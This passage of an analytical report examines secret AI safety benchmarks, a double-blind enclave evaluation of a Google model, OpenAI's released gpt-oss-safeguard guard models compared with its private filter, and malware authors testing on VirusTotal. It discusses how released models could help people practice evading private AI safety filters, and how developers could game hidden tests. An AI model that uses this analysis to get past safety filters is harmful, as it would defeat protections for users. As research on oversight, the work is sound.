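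### Whether outsiders can check a secret test

Outsiders can learn from a published design what the operator meant to test, but not whether the hidden items fit that description, whether the answer key is right or whether the grader applies the stated policy. Truong and colleagues concede this about SEAL, whose results other researchers can't reproduce or analyze case by case. The main remedies they propose are better documentation and third-party audits.

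AILuminate offers a further remedy because its practice prompts are a random sample of the same pool as the official ones. If reviewers found that 60 of the 1,200 practice prompts were ambiguous, they could infer that between about 4% and 6% of the official prompts had the same fault. They could not infer this from a sample that the operator had chosen by hand. Publishing sample items has this benefit whether or not it helps developers.

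The inference will weaken if MLCommons replaces official prompts without updating the practice set to match. MLCommons intends to publish its criteria for replacing prompts and to keep a record, which an auditor could inspect, of who wrote each prompt and why it was included.

A random sample cannot show that the grader is reliable, however. Ghosh and colleagues consider the grader's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and they estimate that the resulting margin of error can span several grades. To show how reliable the grader is, the operator would have to publish its error rates or let an auditor examine it in confidence.

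### Testers with paying clients

Secrecy matters more when the tester has a financial interest in the result. Truong and colleagues warn that a company that sells consulting services or access to a benchmark may shape the test, perhaps only slightly, to suit its clients. Their clearest example is Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks AI models on secret questions. If the same people design the test and the training data, a client's model may have practiced the kind of task that appears in the test, even if no questions leak. Even an auditor who saw all the questions would find it hard to distinguish this practice from real skill.

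MLCommons is a nonprofit with ties to the industry. For the first official results, Ghosh and colleagues selected chatbots from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and companies that sponsored the work could have their own products included. Employees of Google and Meta helped write the paper. Outsiders have to take the benchmark's fairness largely on trust, although including a company is not the same as favoring it, and industry experts probably improved the benchmark.

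MLCommons answers that its directors have a legal duty to the organization, that working groups define the tests in an open process, and that several outside suppliers wrote the prompts. It adds that companies have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. The first three points are safeguards for the prompts and the policy. The last is hard to reconcile with MLCommons keeping its prompts and grader secret on the assumption that developers might try to cheat.

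None of these safeguards covers the grader. Ghosh and colleagues combined several models partly because a single one might favor chatbots from its own developer. The guard models they considered include some from Meta and Google, but they don't disclose which ones they chose. MLCommons could check the grader against human reviewers and publish its error rates for each company's chatbots, which would expose any favoritism while keeping the grader secret.

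AVERI, a nonprofit that studies and conducts audits of AI developers, refuses cash from the leading AI companies and their executives but accepts credits for using their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Its director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry could pool its funding for audits, or that "auditees can pay but not select". The second rule would remove a tester's reason to please a client in the hope of repeat business, but not the subtler problem at Scale AI, whose other products may resemble its test.

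### The double-blind pilot

In an ordinary official test, MLCommons sends its prompts to the servers that run the chatbot. Thousands of hazardous requests would normally trigger the provider's abuse filters, so MLCommons gets permission in advance. The provider therefore knows a test is coming, and MLCommons has to trust it not to keep the prompts. NIST avoids this problem because vendors hand over their software, but AI companies rarely give outsiders a copy of their best models.

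In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to spare both sides from having to compromise. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, with reserved AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts.

Both tests took place in an *enclave*, a computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software that is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure in seven steps:

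1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it. The tester prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that party the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
3. Each side requests the signed fingerprint and checks that the enclave is running the agreed software.
4. If necessary, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test, so that each can write code that works with the other's.
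5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, and may black out passages that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program certifies that the blacked-out passages use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to whichever party they agreed on.

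In the pilot, software from the nonprofit OpenMined coordinated these steps. The steps kept AVERI from seeing the weights and Google from seeing the prompts or responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses.

The protection was weaker than the full design would provide. Google's model depended on proprietary code that the team couldn't replace in time, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code or check it against the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild some parts of the enclave's software to confirm that they match the published source. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems and report that AVERI knowingly accepted the first.

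Isaac and colleagues also disclose that Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave is designed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer work together against its users. In this test, the cloud provider was Google, the company that was not supposed to see the prompts. Isaac and colleagues state flatly that Google cannot see them, a stronger claim than the technical report supports. There is no sign that Google tried to look, but a test for a less trusted developer should probably run on a cloud the developer doesn't run.

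Even a flawless enclave would show only that the prompts stayed secret, not that they measure safety, that the grader judges the answers correctly or that a good result predicts good behavior in use. The pilot provides no evidence on these points. MINT Research reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment with a small quantitative part, and that no safety score became public. Because AVERI's staff did the grading, the pilot also provides no evidence about AILuminate's secret grader.

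The seven steps also do not include a check that the model in the enclave is the one customers use. MLCommons defines the system under test as the complete chatbot, with its filters and settings, and treats any change that affects its answers as a different system. A developer could meet this definition only by moving the whole product into the enclave.

Double-blind testing stops a developer from memorizing the hidden prompts, but the developer can still train narrowly for the published hazard categories or on practice prompts from the same pool. It also makes grading errors harder to challenge, because the developer sees neither the prompts nor the responses. Practice tests therefore matter more to an honest developer, because only those tests show individual failures.

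Extra computing may limit the method less than legal agreements and code review, which Trask and colleagues found took the most effort. They put the extra computing at under 5%, based on the chip manufacturer's measurements, but their pilot needed only one graphics processor, and the largest models would need encrypted connections between many. If the method becomes routine, MLCommons could use it to check whether its official prompts have leaked. It could run the official prompts and unused reserve prompts on the same model inside an enclave. If the model did clearly better on the official prompts, and models that predate those prompts' first use did not, leakage would be the most likely explanation.

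## Released guard models compared with private filters

MLCommons lets developers practice offline with an open guard model in place of its secret grader. AI companies also use secret filters to decide which prompts their products accept and which answers they show. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two guard models that anyone can download, and published their scores beside those of Safety Reasoner, the model in its own filters. The scores are close, but they don't show how often the released and internal models would give different verdicts, or which is stricter.

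### The parts of a deployed filter

A filter starts with a written policy that defines violations and gives borderline examples. A model applies the policy to a prompt or an answer. Many guard models return a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the filter acts. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also flags more harmless content. Because large models are slow and expensive, an operator may first use a small, fast classifier to select what the larger model should check. The operator also decides what happens after a violation, such as blocking the answer or sending it to a human reviewer.

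OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company combines small classifiers with Safety Reasoner. For topics such as biology and self-harm, classifiers tuned to miss very little select the relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. For images and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some launches, this kind of checking used up to 16% of total compute.

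OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists further layers of protection. OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests and looks for abuse after the fact. With GPT-5.6, it added activation classifiers, which monitor a model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse.

Running only one part of a multi-part filter can mislead a developer. Suppose the first classifier forwards only 10% of harmless messages, and the second model wrongly flags 5% of the harmless messages it receives. The filter then blocks 0.5% of harmless messages. A developer who ran an exact copy of the second model on all harmless messages would see it flag about 5%, ten times as many, because the filter blocks only what both stages flag. But if the filter also has layers that can block content on their own, as an activation classifier might, it may block something that the copy would pass.

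### What OpenAI released

The two models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, take a policy and a piece of content and return a verdict with their reasoning. OpenAI calls them "an open-weight implementation" of the approach behind Safety Reasoner. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) refers to "the internal version of gpt-oss-safeguard". Both phrases suggest that the released models are closely related to OpenAI's internal ones, but neither phrase means that they return the same verdicts.

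| Part of a filter | What the release contains |
|---|---|
| Policy | A template and a sample policy on spam, but not OpenAI's internal safety policies |
| Model | Two models related to Safety Reasoner |
| First-stage classifier | None; OpenAI suggests that developers add one |
| Threshold | None; the model gives a verdict, not a score |
| Follow-up action | None; developers decide what to do with a verdict |

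*gpt-oss-safeguard* doesn't return a calibrated probability that developers could set a threshold on, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation. Outsiders can use something like the first stage, the small classifiers, because OpenAI says these resemble the ones in its Moderation API. But the API is an online service, so OpenAI receives everything developers test on it.

The internal policies are the most important omission. Without them, gpt-oss-safeguard can only check content against rules the developer has written, so it can't predict what OpenAI would block. OpenAI also often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Even a developer who had obtained the policy from a launch would get false fails once OpenAI relaxed it, and would get false passes if they relied on the relaxed version at the next strict launch.

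### What the scores measure

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three comparisons with Safety Reasoner:

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

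To measure *multi-policy accuracy*, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model's label matched the reference label under every policy. This is why even Safety Reasoner was correct on barely half the texts. The 5.9-point difference between it and the larger released model is hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. If there were ten policies and a model was equally and independently likely to be right on each, Safety Reasoner would be right 93.7% of the time on a single policy and the larger released model 92.6%. With three policies, the figures would be 81% and 77%.

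The other two columns use *F1*, which combines two kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

*TP* is the number of harmful items that the model flags, *FP* the number of harmless items that it flags by mistake, and *FN* the number of harmful items that it misses. Harmless items that it correctly passes don't count.

The 2022 moderation set consists of examples that OpenAI published with an earlier research paper. OpenAI ran this test with its internal policies, one of them adapted to reflect later changes, and found no statistically significant difference between Safety Reasoner and the released models.

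ToxicChat contains real prompts from users of an open-source chatbot. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, the test set has 5,083 prompts, about 7% of them toxic. OpenAI used a short policy written for the evaluation. If each model made as many false flags as misses, Safety Reasoner's lead would amount to only about 10 to 14 fewer errors on the whole set.

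### Why similar scores can hide a large gap

All three tests compare the models with reference labels, not with each other. In the multi-policy test, Safety Reasoner labeled 52.2% of the texts correctly, and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b labeled 46.3% correctly. Their labels could have differed on as few as 5.9% of the texts, if Safety Reasoner was right wherever the released model was and they made the same mistakes where both were wrong. They could also have differed on every text, since the two percentages add up to less than 100 and the models could have been right on entirely different texts. OpenAI has not published the true figure, but it is likely to be closer to the low end because the models are related and probably share many mistakes.

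F1 leaves the direction of the disagreement open too. The 2022 set has 1,680 items, of which 522 are harmful and 1,158 harmless. Two very different models would have an F1 of about 83% on it:

- A lenient model catches 370 of the harmful items, misses 152 and flags nothing harmless.
- A strict model catches all 522 harmful items and wrongly flags 215 harmless ones.

These two models would disagree on 367 items, or 22% of the set. All 367 would be false fails if the strict model were the public version and the lenient one the private gate, and false passes if the roles were reversed. Equal scores are therefore no evidence either way about whether gpt-oss-safeguard is more conservative than Safety Reasoner.

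OpenAI could easily settle the question. It has already run the models on the same texts, so for each pair of models it only needs to count how many texts both passed, how many both flagged, and how many each flagged alone. These counts wouldn't reveal any of the policies. But they would describe only the models, so a developer who wanted to predict the complete filter would need the same counts for the filter.

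### The effect of a different policy

A later test suggests that the models' scores depend heavily on the policy they are given. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) ran the released models on the 2022 set with a policy written by their company, Reflection. The larger model's F1 fell to 61.9%, from OpenAI's figure of 82.9%, and the smaller model's fell to 72.0%.

The labels in this set follow OpenAI's rules, so part of the drop may come from the models correctly applying Reflection's policy instead. Ovalle and colleagues therefore removed the items whose labels appeared to conflict with that policy. On the remaining items, the larger model scored 74.3% and the smaller one 83.1%. The two companies' tests may also have differed in other ways, such as how long the models reasoned.

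Even so, replacing OpenAI's policies with another company's lowered the released models' scores by 11 and 21 points on a set where the models had matched Safety Reasoner. For a developer who wants to predict OpenAI's filter, not having the policies is probably a bigger obstacle than not having the model.

The same model can also seem vigilant in one test and negligent in another. On Reflection's own benchmark, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 66% of harmful requests while flagging no more than 5% of safe ones. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, found that it caught only 25% of the harmful items in a collection of 79,331. Most of that collection came from a dataset of text snippets whose labels depend on an automatic toxicity score, and many policies would presumably allow some of the snippets that it counts as harmful. (Harsh and colleagues call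 models that rarely flag anything "conservative", which is the opposite of the sense used here.)

### Other released models

Meta's Llama Guard has a clearer standard than gpt-oss-safeguard because its rules are public, so a developer can read them and check whether the model applies them. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) explains that early versions used six categories written by Meta, and later ones use a list of 13 hazards from MLCommons. Llama Guard is a public version of a secret test only when somebody uses it that way, as MLCommons does.

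*Qwen3Guard*, from Alibaba, also has built-in rules, but it sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, and lets users choose between a strict setting that treats controversial content as a violation and a loose one that doesn't. In Ovalle and colleagues' test, the strict setting flagged 29.3% of safe requests and the loose setting flagged 5.9%. Harsh and colleagues found that a smaller version caught 84% of harmful content on the strict setting and 47% on the loose one. An operator could publish a model like this and advise users to choose the strict setting, but whether that made the model conservative would still depend on the private filter.

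It is less clear whether Google's *ShieldGemma* has fixed definitions of unsafe content. OpenAI's guide lists it with Llama Guard among models that do, but Artificial Analysis tested it by putting its own guideline in a slot the model provides for one.

Mistral released *Shieldstral* in August 2026. The user asks a yes-or-no question about a text or image, such as whether it promotes violence, and the model returns a score. According to *Shieldstral* (2026), the default threshold is 0.5, and the training data included instructions to be strict, moderate or lenient. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes training on public and generated data and does not claim that the model imitates a private filter.

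Ovalle and colleagues built *Iris Content Guard*, a model that returns a score for each of 14 types of harm. They trained it partly to reproduce the probabilities given by a larger model that Reflection has not released. They don't describe the larger model as a filter in use, and they don't report how often the two models agree.

Because Iris returns scores, a developer can adjust how strict it is. It caught 88.6% of harmful requests when allowed to flag at most 10% of safe ones, and 78.6% when the limit was 5%. Ovalle and colleagues derived similar scores for gpt-oss-safeguard from the probabilities behind its verdicts, but these cluster near 0 and 1, so small changes to the threshold have large effects. When they lowered the limit on wrongly flagged responses from 10% to 5%, the 20b model went from catching 67% of harmful responses to catching 35%. Developers who want to make gpt-oss-safeguard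 slightly stricter or more lenient will probably do better by rewriting the policy.

OpenAI has released a second model with a private counterpart. This model, Privacy Filter, finds personal details such as phone numbers in a text so that software can mask them. It came out on April 22, 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally. In its announcement, OpenAI reports an F1 of 96% for the released version on a public benchmark but gives no score for the internal one. It also reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of data raised F1 on a specialized task from 54% to 96%. Two versions of one model can therefore behave very differently, so a shared origin is weak evidence that a released model and a private one will agree.

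The makers' documents cited here cover four releases, and they link only OpenAI's two to a filter that the maker runs. OpenAI doesn't claim that either release can predict the private filter's verdicts.

### What developers do with the released models

OpenAI's guide recommends gpt-oss-safeguard to developers who run their own safety checks. They can use it to label posts, flag cases for human moderators, or test a new policy before adopting it. Early testers included the chat platform Discord and ROOST, an organization that develops open-source safety tools.

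Some evidence suggests that the models help with this work. In the multi-policy test, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3%, while the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from scored 32.5%. For the smaller pair, the figures were 43.6% and 32.1%. *SafePro* (2026), a study of AI agents doing professional work, tested the 20b model with a custom policy and found that it recognized unsafe instructions far better than Qwen3Guard did, though general-purpose models acting as judges were much more accurate than either. OpenAI cautions that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard.

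These results measure only how accurately the models label content. OpenAI's launch documents don't describe anyone using the models to find faults before facing a private filter, and they don't measure whether any product became safer. A company that builds on OpenAI's models could plausibly use gpt-oss-safeguard to look for innocent requests that OpenAI might block, but it would have to guess at OpenAI's policy.

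### The dispute over releasing them

Critics worry that people could use a released model to practice evading a private filter. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* warns in general terms that determined adversaries can exploit access to a model's weights. Cisco sells a competing form of protection, so it has an interest in the warning, but the concern is reasonable.

This kind of practice helps only if the private filter makes the same mistakes as the released model. OpenAI's technical report doesn't address this. Its safety tests cover the use of gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, and measure, for example, how often the model produces content that OpenAI prohibits.

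Publishing an overall agreement rate would not show how much the released model helps people evade the private filter either, because harmful content is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful, that the released model and the private filter each miss 20 of them, and that both allow every harmless message. If they miss the same 20, they agree on every message, and any harmful message that gets past the released model also gets past the filter. If they miss 20 entirely different ones, they still agree on 99.6% of messages, but the filter catches every harmful message that the released model misses. An honest developer would hardly notice the difference between these two cases, but it would matter a great deal to someone trying to evade the filter. An operator would therefore need to measure separately how often both miss the same harmful messages, and even that rate would cover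 only messages that nobody had yet revised to avoid detection.

Supporters of release reply that people find faults sooner when they can study the models openly. Vinay Rao, ROOST's chief technology officer, argued in OpenAI's announcement that organizations "deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies". OpenAI similarly said of Privacy Filter that privacy tools should be easier to inspect and improve.

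Outsiders do find faults in released models. Harsh and colleagues found that Llama Guard missed 19% of harmful content in categories where the harm is explicit, but 83% where it is implicit. Nobody outside OpenAI could run such a test on Safety Reasoner. But Harsh and colleagues don't report whether Meta corrected the problem. They also don't compare Llama Guard with a model that stayed private, so their results can't show that releasing a model helps people find its faults sooner.

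Both arguments also depend on whether the private filter shares the released model's faults. A fault that outsiders find in the released model helps its maker repair the filter only if the filter has the same fault, and only then can anyone use what they practiced on the released model to evade the filter. A released model that closely resembles the filter is therefore more useful for both repair and evasion.

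The consequences depend on who finds the fault first and whether they report it. OpenAI says it can update Safety Reasoner's policies faster than it could retrain a classifier, so it could quickly fix a reported fault if a policy change is enough. Someone who kept the fault secret could use it until OpenAI noticed. OpenAI hasn't published how often either happens, but the same dispute over public virus scanners has been documented for longer.

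## Antivirus: what records of public scanning services show

Anyone can upload a file to the VirusTotal website and see which of dozens of antivirus programs flag it. According to Virus Bulletin (2018), the Spanish security company Hispasec launched the site in 2004 and Google bought it in 2012. VirusTotal keeps the files, so researchers can search past uploads for signs of malware authors testing their work. Nobody can search for such testing when people download a guard model and run it on their own computers.

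### How VirusTotal works

An antivirus *engine* is the part of a product that examines files. VirusTotal started with 11 engines and now runs about 70. It receives more than two million files a day, according to *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022).

VirusTotal gives no overall verdict on a file. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large collection of Android apps, gives the example of a file that 34 of 72 engines flag. A file flagged by only one or two engines may well be harmless, but one flagged by eight or more is far more likely to be malicious. Users have to choose how many detections they require before treating a file as malicious. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, surveyed 115 research papers that relied on VirusTotal and found that 50 counted a file as malicious if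 a single engine flagged it.

According to Harley and Canto's *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (2011), public scanning services are intended for members of the public checking suspicious files, security companies sorting new samples, and software makers finding out whether any engine wrongly flags their product. Harley worked for the antivirus company ESET and Canto for Hispasec.

Each vendor's private gate is the product on a customer's computer that decides whether a file may run. The public version is the vendor's engine on VirusTotal. Vendors keep their detection rules secret, but anyone can buy the product and try files on it. VirusTotal mainly offers a malware author convenience, because one upload replaces buying and maintaining dozens of products.

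VirusTotal's *Why don't you have statistics comparing antivirus performance?* gives three reasons why its results can differ from those of the products people use:

- VirusTotal runs command-line versions of the engines. A desktop product may also watch what a program does once it starts, and may include a firewall.
- Some engines come from products that guard a company's network. These can be more aggressive, because their false alarms are less visible.
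- Some vendors choose a different sensitivity setting for VirusTotal from the one their customers get.

The first difference would make the public engines miss threats that a desktop product catches, while the second would make them stricter. Harley and Canto describe a competitive reason for vendors to be strict as well, since a vendor that doesn't flag a doubtful file, out of caution, looks worse than a competitor that does.

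### Comparing the engines with desktop products

To measure the difference, Zhu and colleagues found 36 vendors on VirusTotal that also offered a desktop product. They installed each product on a separate virtual Windows computer and scanned the same 356 files with both the desktop and VirusTotal versions. They repeated the scans on four different days. In the main test, they kept the virtual computers offline so that the products could not consult their vendors' servers.

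The researchers prepared or checked the files themselves, so they knew which were harmful. The 120 harmful files were versions of four known ransomware programs (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment), altered so that they were new to every engine. The harmless files included 80 versions of two programs altered in the same way. Legitimate companies make similar alterations to protect their code from copying.

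| Test files | Number | Average disagreement between a vendor's two versions |
|---|---|---|
| Altered ransomware, first set | 60 | 25.4% |
| Altered ransomware, second set | 60 | 29.2% |
| Altered harmless programs | 80 | 23.4% |
| Unaltered harmless programs | 156 | 0% |

Across all 356 files, the gap for an average vendor is about 14%. That figure depends entirely on the mix of files, because the two versions never disagreed about unaltered harmless software.

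For 25 of the 36 vendors, the VirusTotal engine caught a larger share of the malware than the desktop product did. For 26 vendors, a larger share of the desktop product's alarms were correct than of the VirusTotal engine's. Zhu and colleagues call the desktop products conservative, meaning that they raise fewer false alarms. The difference was extreme for ZoneAlarm, Tencent and Qihoo-360. Their desktop products flagged none of the first set of ransomware, while their VirusTotal engines flagged most of it.

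Some products may do much of their analysis on remote servers, so testing them offline could have exaggerated the gap. Zhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an internet connection. Thirteen products gave different results, and the gap narrowed, but the desktop products still tended to be less strict.

The result is also limited because all the malware came from four ransomware programs. An earlier study of phishing websites, which Zhu and colleagues cite, found the opposite, with vendors' engines on VirusTotal catching fewer sites than the vendors' own services. The averages also don't show how many files passed on VirusTotal but failed on the desktop, so the rate of false passes is unknown. A later paper, *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities*, still described the reliability of VirusTotal's engines as poorly understood.

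Most importantly, Zhu and colleagues compared file scans and did not test the protection that starts when a program runs. VirusTotal lists that protection first among the differences between its engines and desktop products. A public engine can be stricter than the desktop product at scanning files and still miss malware that the complete product would stop. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) argues that a low VirusTotal count doesn't mean the malware can run on a customer's computer, though some security researchers cite such counts as evidence that antivirus products fail.

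When VirusTotal flags ransomware that the desktop product would miss, the result is a false fail, even though VirusTotal is right and the desktop product is wrong. A ransomware author who trusts the result either does more work than needed to get past the desktop scan or gives up, as the formal models of a conservative public version predict. Zhu and colleagues did not study ransomware authors, so their results can't show how many give up.

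A clean result may not last. Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 new files and rescanned them every day for more than a year. Fewer than 10% of the files kept the same label from all 65 engines throughout. More than half of the label changes were soon reversed, and about 15% happened when the engine's version number and update date were unchanged from the day before.

### Two searches for malware authors

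For *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched the records of Anubis, a public *sandbox*. A sandbox runs a program in isolation and reports what it does, so the program's author can use it to check whether the program behaves as planned.

The researchers started with 32,294,094 submissions from 2006 to 2013. They removed nearly 26 million that came from companies, universities and others who submitted files in bulk. They also removed files that had already appeared elsewhere, because an author's drafts should be new. They then set aside about 63,000 files whose code they could not readily inspect, which left 121,856 candidates.

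Successive drafts of a program should resemble each other and be submitted close together. Graziano and colleagues therefore sorted very similar files submitted within a week of each other into 5,972 groups. They trained a classifier on 157 groups hand-labeled by an expert, and it flagged 3,038 groups as probable cases of development. Antivirus engines detected malware in 1,474 of these. Many of the others contained small programs that only collected information about the sandbox.

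Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Android Malware Development on Public Malware Scanning Platforms*, looked for the same behavior on VirusTotal. They monitored all submissions for 102 days, from October 2015 to January 2016, and focused on Android files. They first used a classifier to pick out suspicious submitters from basic records, such as the time and origin of each submission. They then analyzed those submitters' files for signs that the submitters had written them.

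| | Anubis | VirusTotal |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions examined | 32 million | 153 million |
| Left after the first stage | 121,856 files | 3,078 submitters |
| Cases found | 3,038 groups of files | 1,623 submitters, with 13,855 files |
| Cases checked by hand | 20 | 406 |
| Mistakes found in the check | 0 | 2 |

The check of 20 groups is too small to be very reassuring, since the true error rate could be as high as 14%. The check of 406 submitters is much stronger. One of its two mistakes involved a chat app developer who had tested several versions of the app on VirusTotal. Some engines flagged the app as unwanted, but it was not malware.

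When the submitters first uploaded their 13,855 files, 8,833 of them (64%) were not detected by any engine. Analysts examined 890 of the undetected files and judged all of them malicious, 752 because they resembled known malware and 138 after closer examination. Huang and colleagues had selected submitters who seemed to be developing new malware, and some of the files were only components of it, so the 64% is not a general failure rate for antivirus programs.

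### What the authors seem to have learned

A malware author whose first upload goes undetected learns that the file passes, but has no detections to eliminate. To find authors who made progress, Huang and colleagues looked for sequences of similar malware in which fewer engines flagged a later version than an earlier one.

They found 99 such sequences. In 45, the number of detections fell to zero, and in 26 of those it fell within about half an hour. Some submitters produced several sequences, so at most 6% of the 1,623 visibly reduced their detections. This is the closest either study comes to measuring whether people learn evasion from a public scanner.

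The true figure could be lower or higher. Zhu and colleagues found that engines sometimes change their verdict on an unchanged file, so a small drop may have had nothing to do with the author's revisions. But an author could also read a result on VirusTotal and then test the next version elsewhere or under another account, and Huang and colleagues would not have seen that progress.

### Why 1.9% is not the rate of abuse

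Of the 85,899 submitters who uploaded Android files during the study, 1,623 (1.9%) were suspected malware authors. Abuse could be more common than this, because the system misses some authors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it misses those who upload only one version from each account and those who use private services. They checked a quarter of the submitters whom the classifier had flagged but the second stage had rejected, and found no malware authors among them. They don't report a similar check of the 82,821 submitters whom the classifier never flagged.

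Some of the 1,623 accounts also did not belong to criminals, or did not belong to separate people. Huang and colleagues traced 13 accounts to a university in Singapore, where a security researcher was testing antivirus engines for a conference paper. In all, 234 accounts fell into 78 groups, with similar malware within each group. If each group was a single author, the total drops to 1,467.

The percentage also doesn't measure harm. VirusTotal received about 500,000 Android files a day, or roughly 51 million over the period, so the 13,855 suspect files were about 0.03% of the total. But a few of them could do more harm than all the rest. One submitter's files belonged to a large, ongoing campaign that used fake login screens to steal bank passwords. Huang and colleagues didn't count how many phones any of the malware reached.

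Graziano and colleagues found some evidence of harm. The antivirus company Symantec detected 228 files from their suspect groups on customers' computers, on average 135 days after someone submitted them to Anubis. Some were found on more than 1,000 computers. The real numbers were probably higher, because only a subset of Symantec's customers shared this data. But the researchers could not tell whether testing on Anubis had made these files more successful.

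### What defenders gain from the uploads

VirusTotal forwards malware to the antivirus companies that failed to detect it. In 2011, it forwarded tens of thousands of potentially infected files a day, according to Harley and Canto. A malware author who tests a program there before releasing it is therefore giving it to the companies whose products it is meant to evade.

The uploads can also reveal information about a program's author. Graziano and colleagues could track what changed from one version of a program to the next. In more than 1,800 groups, a file tried to contact the network it had been submitted from, which could help investigators find the author's computer.

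But a scanning service can receive a malicious file without anyone noticing it. Graziano and colleagues looked up 12 well-known hacking campaigns, including Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. In every case, Anubis had received at least one of the files between one and 44 months before the campaign became public, but nobody had recognized what it was. These submissions were probably not attackers testing their malware, because the malware was already in use and several of the files came from large universities.

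Huang and colleagues saw a similar delay on VirusTotal. In December 2015 they began rescanning files from the submitters they had identified. Over the next three weeks, antivirus engines detected fewer than 500 (about 6%) of the 7,789 files that no engine had detected before. The rescanned files included 198 that analysts had confirmed as malicious, and engines detected only two of those. Automatic sharing had evidently achieved little in that time. The researchers then reported the files to the antivirus companies and stopped rescanning, so they can't say how much the reports helped.

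In more recent data, scanners often detect initially missed files sooner. Van Liebergen and colleagues analyzed a year of VirusTotal reports, from December 2020 to December 2021. About 600,000 files, or 0.3% of all new files, had no detections at first but at least four later. Half of these reached four detections within seven days.

The two results aren't comparable, however, because Van Liebergen and colleagues counted files from everyone, including victims and security companies, and their figure covers only malware that engines eventually caught. They found another 190,000 files that still had no detections but closely resembled known malware. They repeat the claim that malware authors often test on VirusTotal, but they cite the earlier studies for it rather than counting authors again.

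The researchers measured how early VirusTotal receives malware. About 2.1 million new files that at least one engine flagged also appeared on the devices of a large security company's customers. VirusTotal received 39% of these files before the company saw them on a customer's device, but it received the typical file about four hours after the company did. Uploads can therefore give early warning of a sizable minority of malware, whether they come from the malware's authors or from someone else.

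### Scanning services that share nothing

Malware authors who know that VirusTotal shares files can use other scanning services. In 2011, Harley and Canto were already describing services for criminals whose selling point was that they did not share samples with security companies. One criminal network gave its distributors statistics on how many antivirus programs detected its malware, and sent them a new version once most of the programs detected it.

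On May 27, 2025, American authorities, working with the Dutch and Finnish police, seized four internet domains and the server behind them. In *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas says the sites offered services to make malware harder to detect and *counter-antivirus* tools, which let criminals test whether antivirus programs detect their malware. Investigators had bought the services undercover. According to court documents, email addresses and other data they reviewed connected the services to ransomware groups with victims in the United States and abroad.

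The American statement does not name the sites in its text. In *Key service for malware developers taken offline*, the Dutch police identified the main one as AVCheck and called it one of the largest services of its kind. TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware* connects AVCheck's web address to the Texas warrant. According to heise's *Operation Endgame*, VirusTotal stores every file, whereas AVCheck offered malware authors discretion.

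That discretion ended when investigators exploited the administrators' mistakes and found usernames, email addresses and payment details in the database, according to TechNadu's *Operation Endgame*. The Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. In January 2026, they arrested a 33-year-old Dutch man at Amsterdam's airport on suspicion of running the service, according to Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026).

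The Dutch police describe a good counter-antivirus service as essential for malware attacks. If so, testing helps criminals substantially, and the seizure of AVCheck should have made attacks harder, at least until a replacement appeared. But neither the Dutch nor the American statement includes the number of files customers tested on AVCheck or a comparison of malware from before and after the seizure. The police also have an interest in presenting the service they closed as important.

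### Honest software makers and false alarms

An honest software maker, whose program normally contains no malware, uses VirusTotal for a different reason: to learn whether customers will see a false warning.

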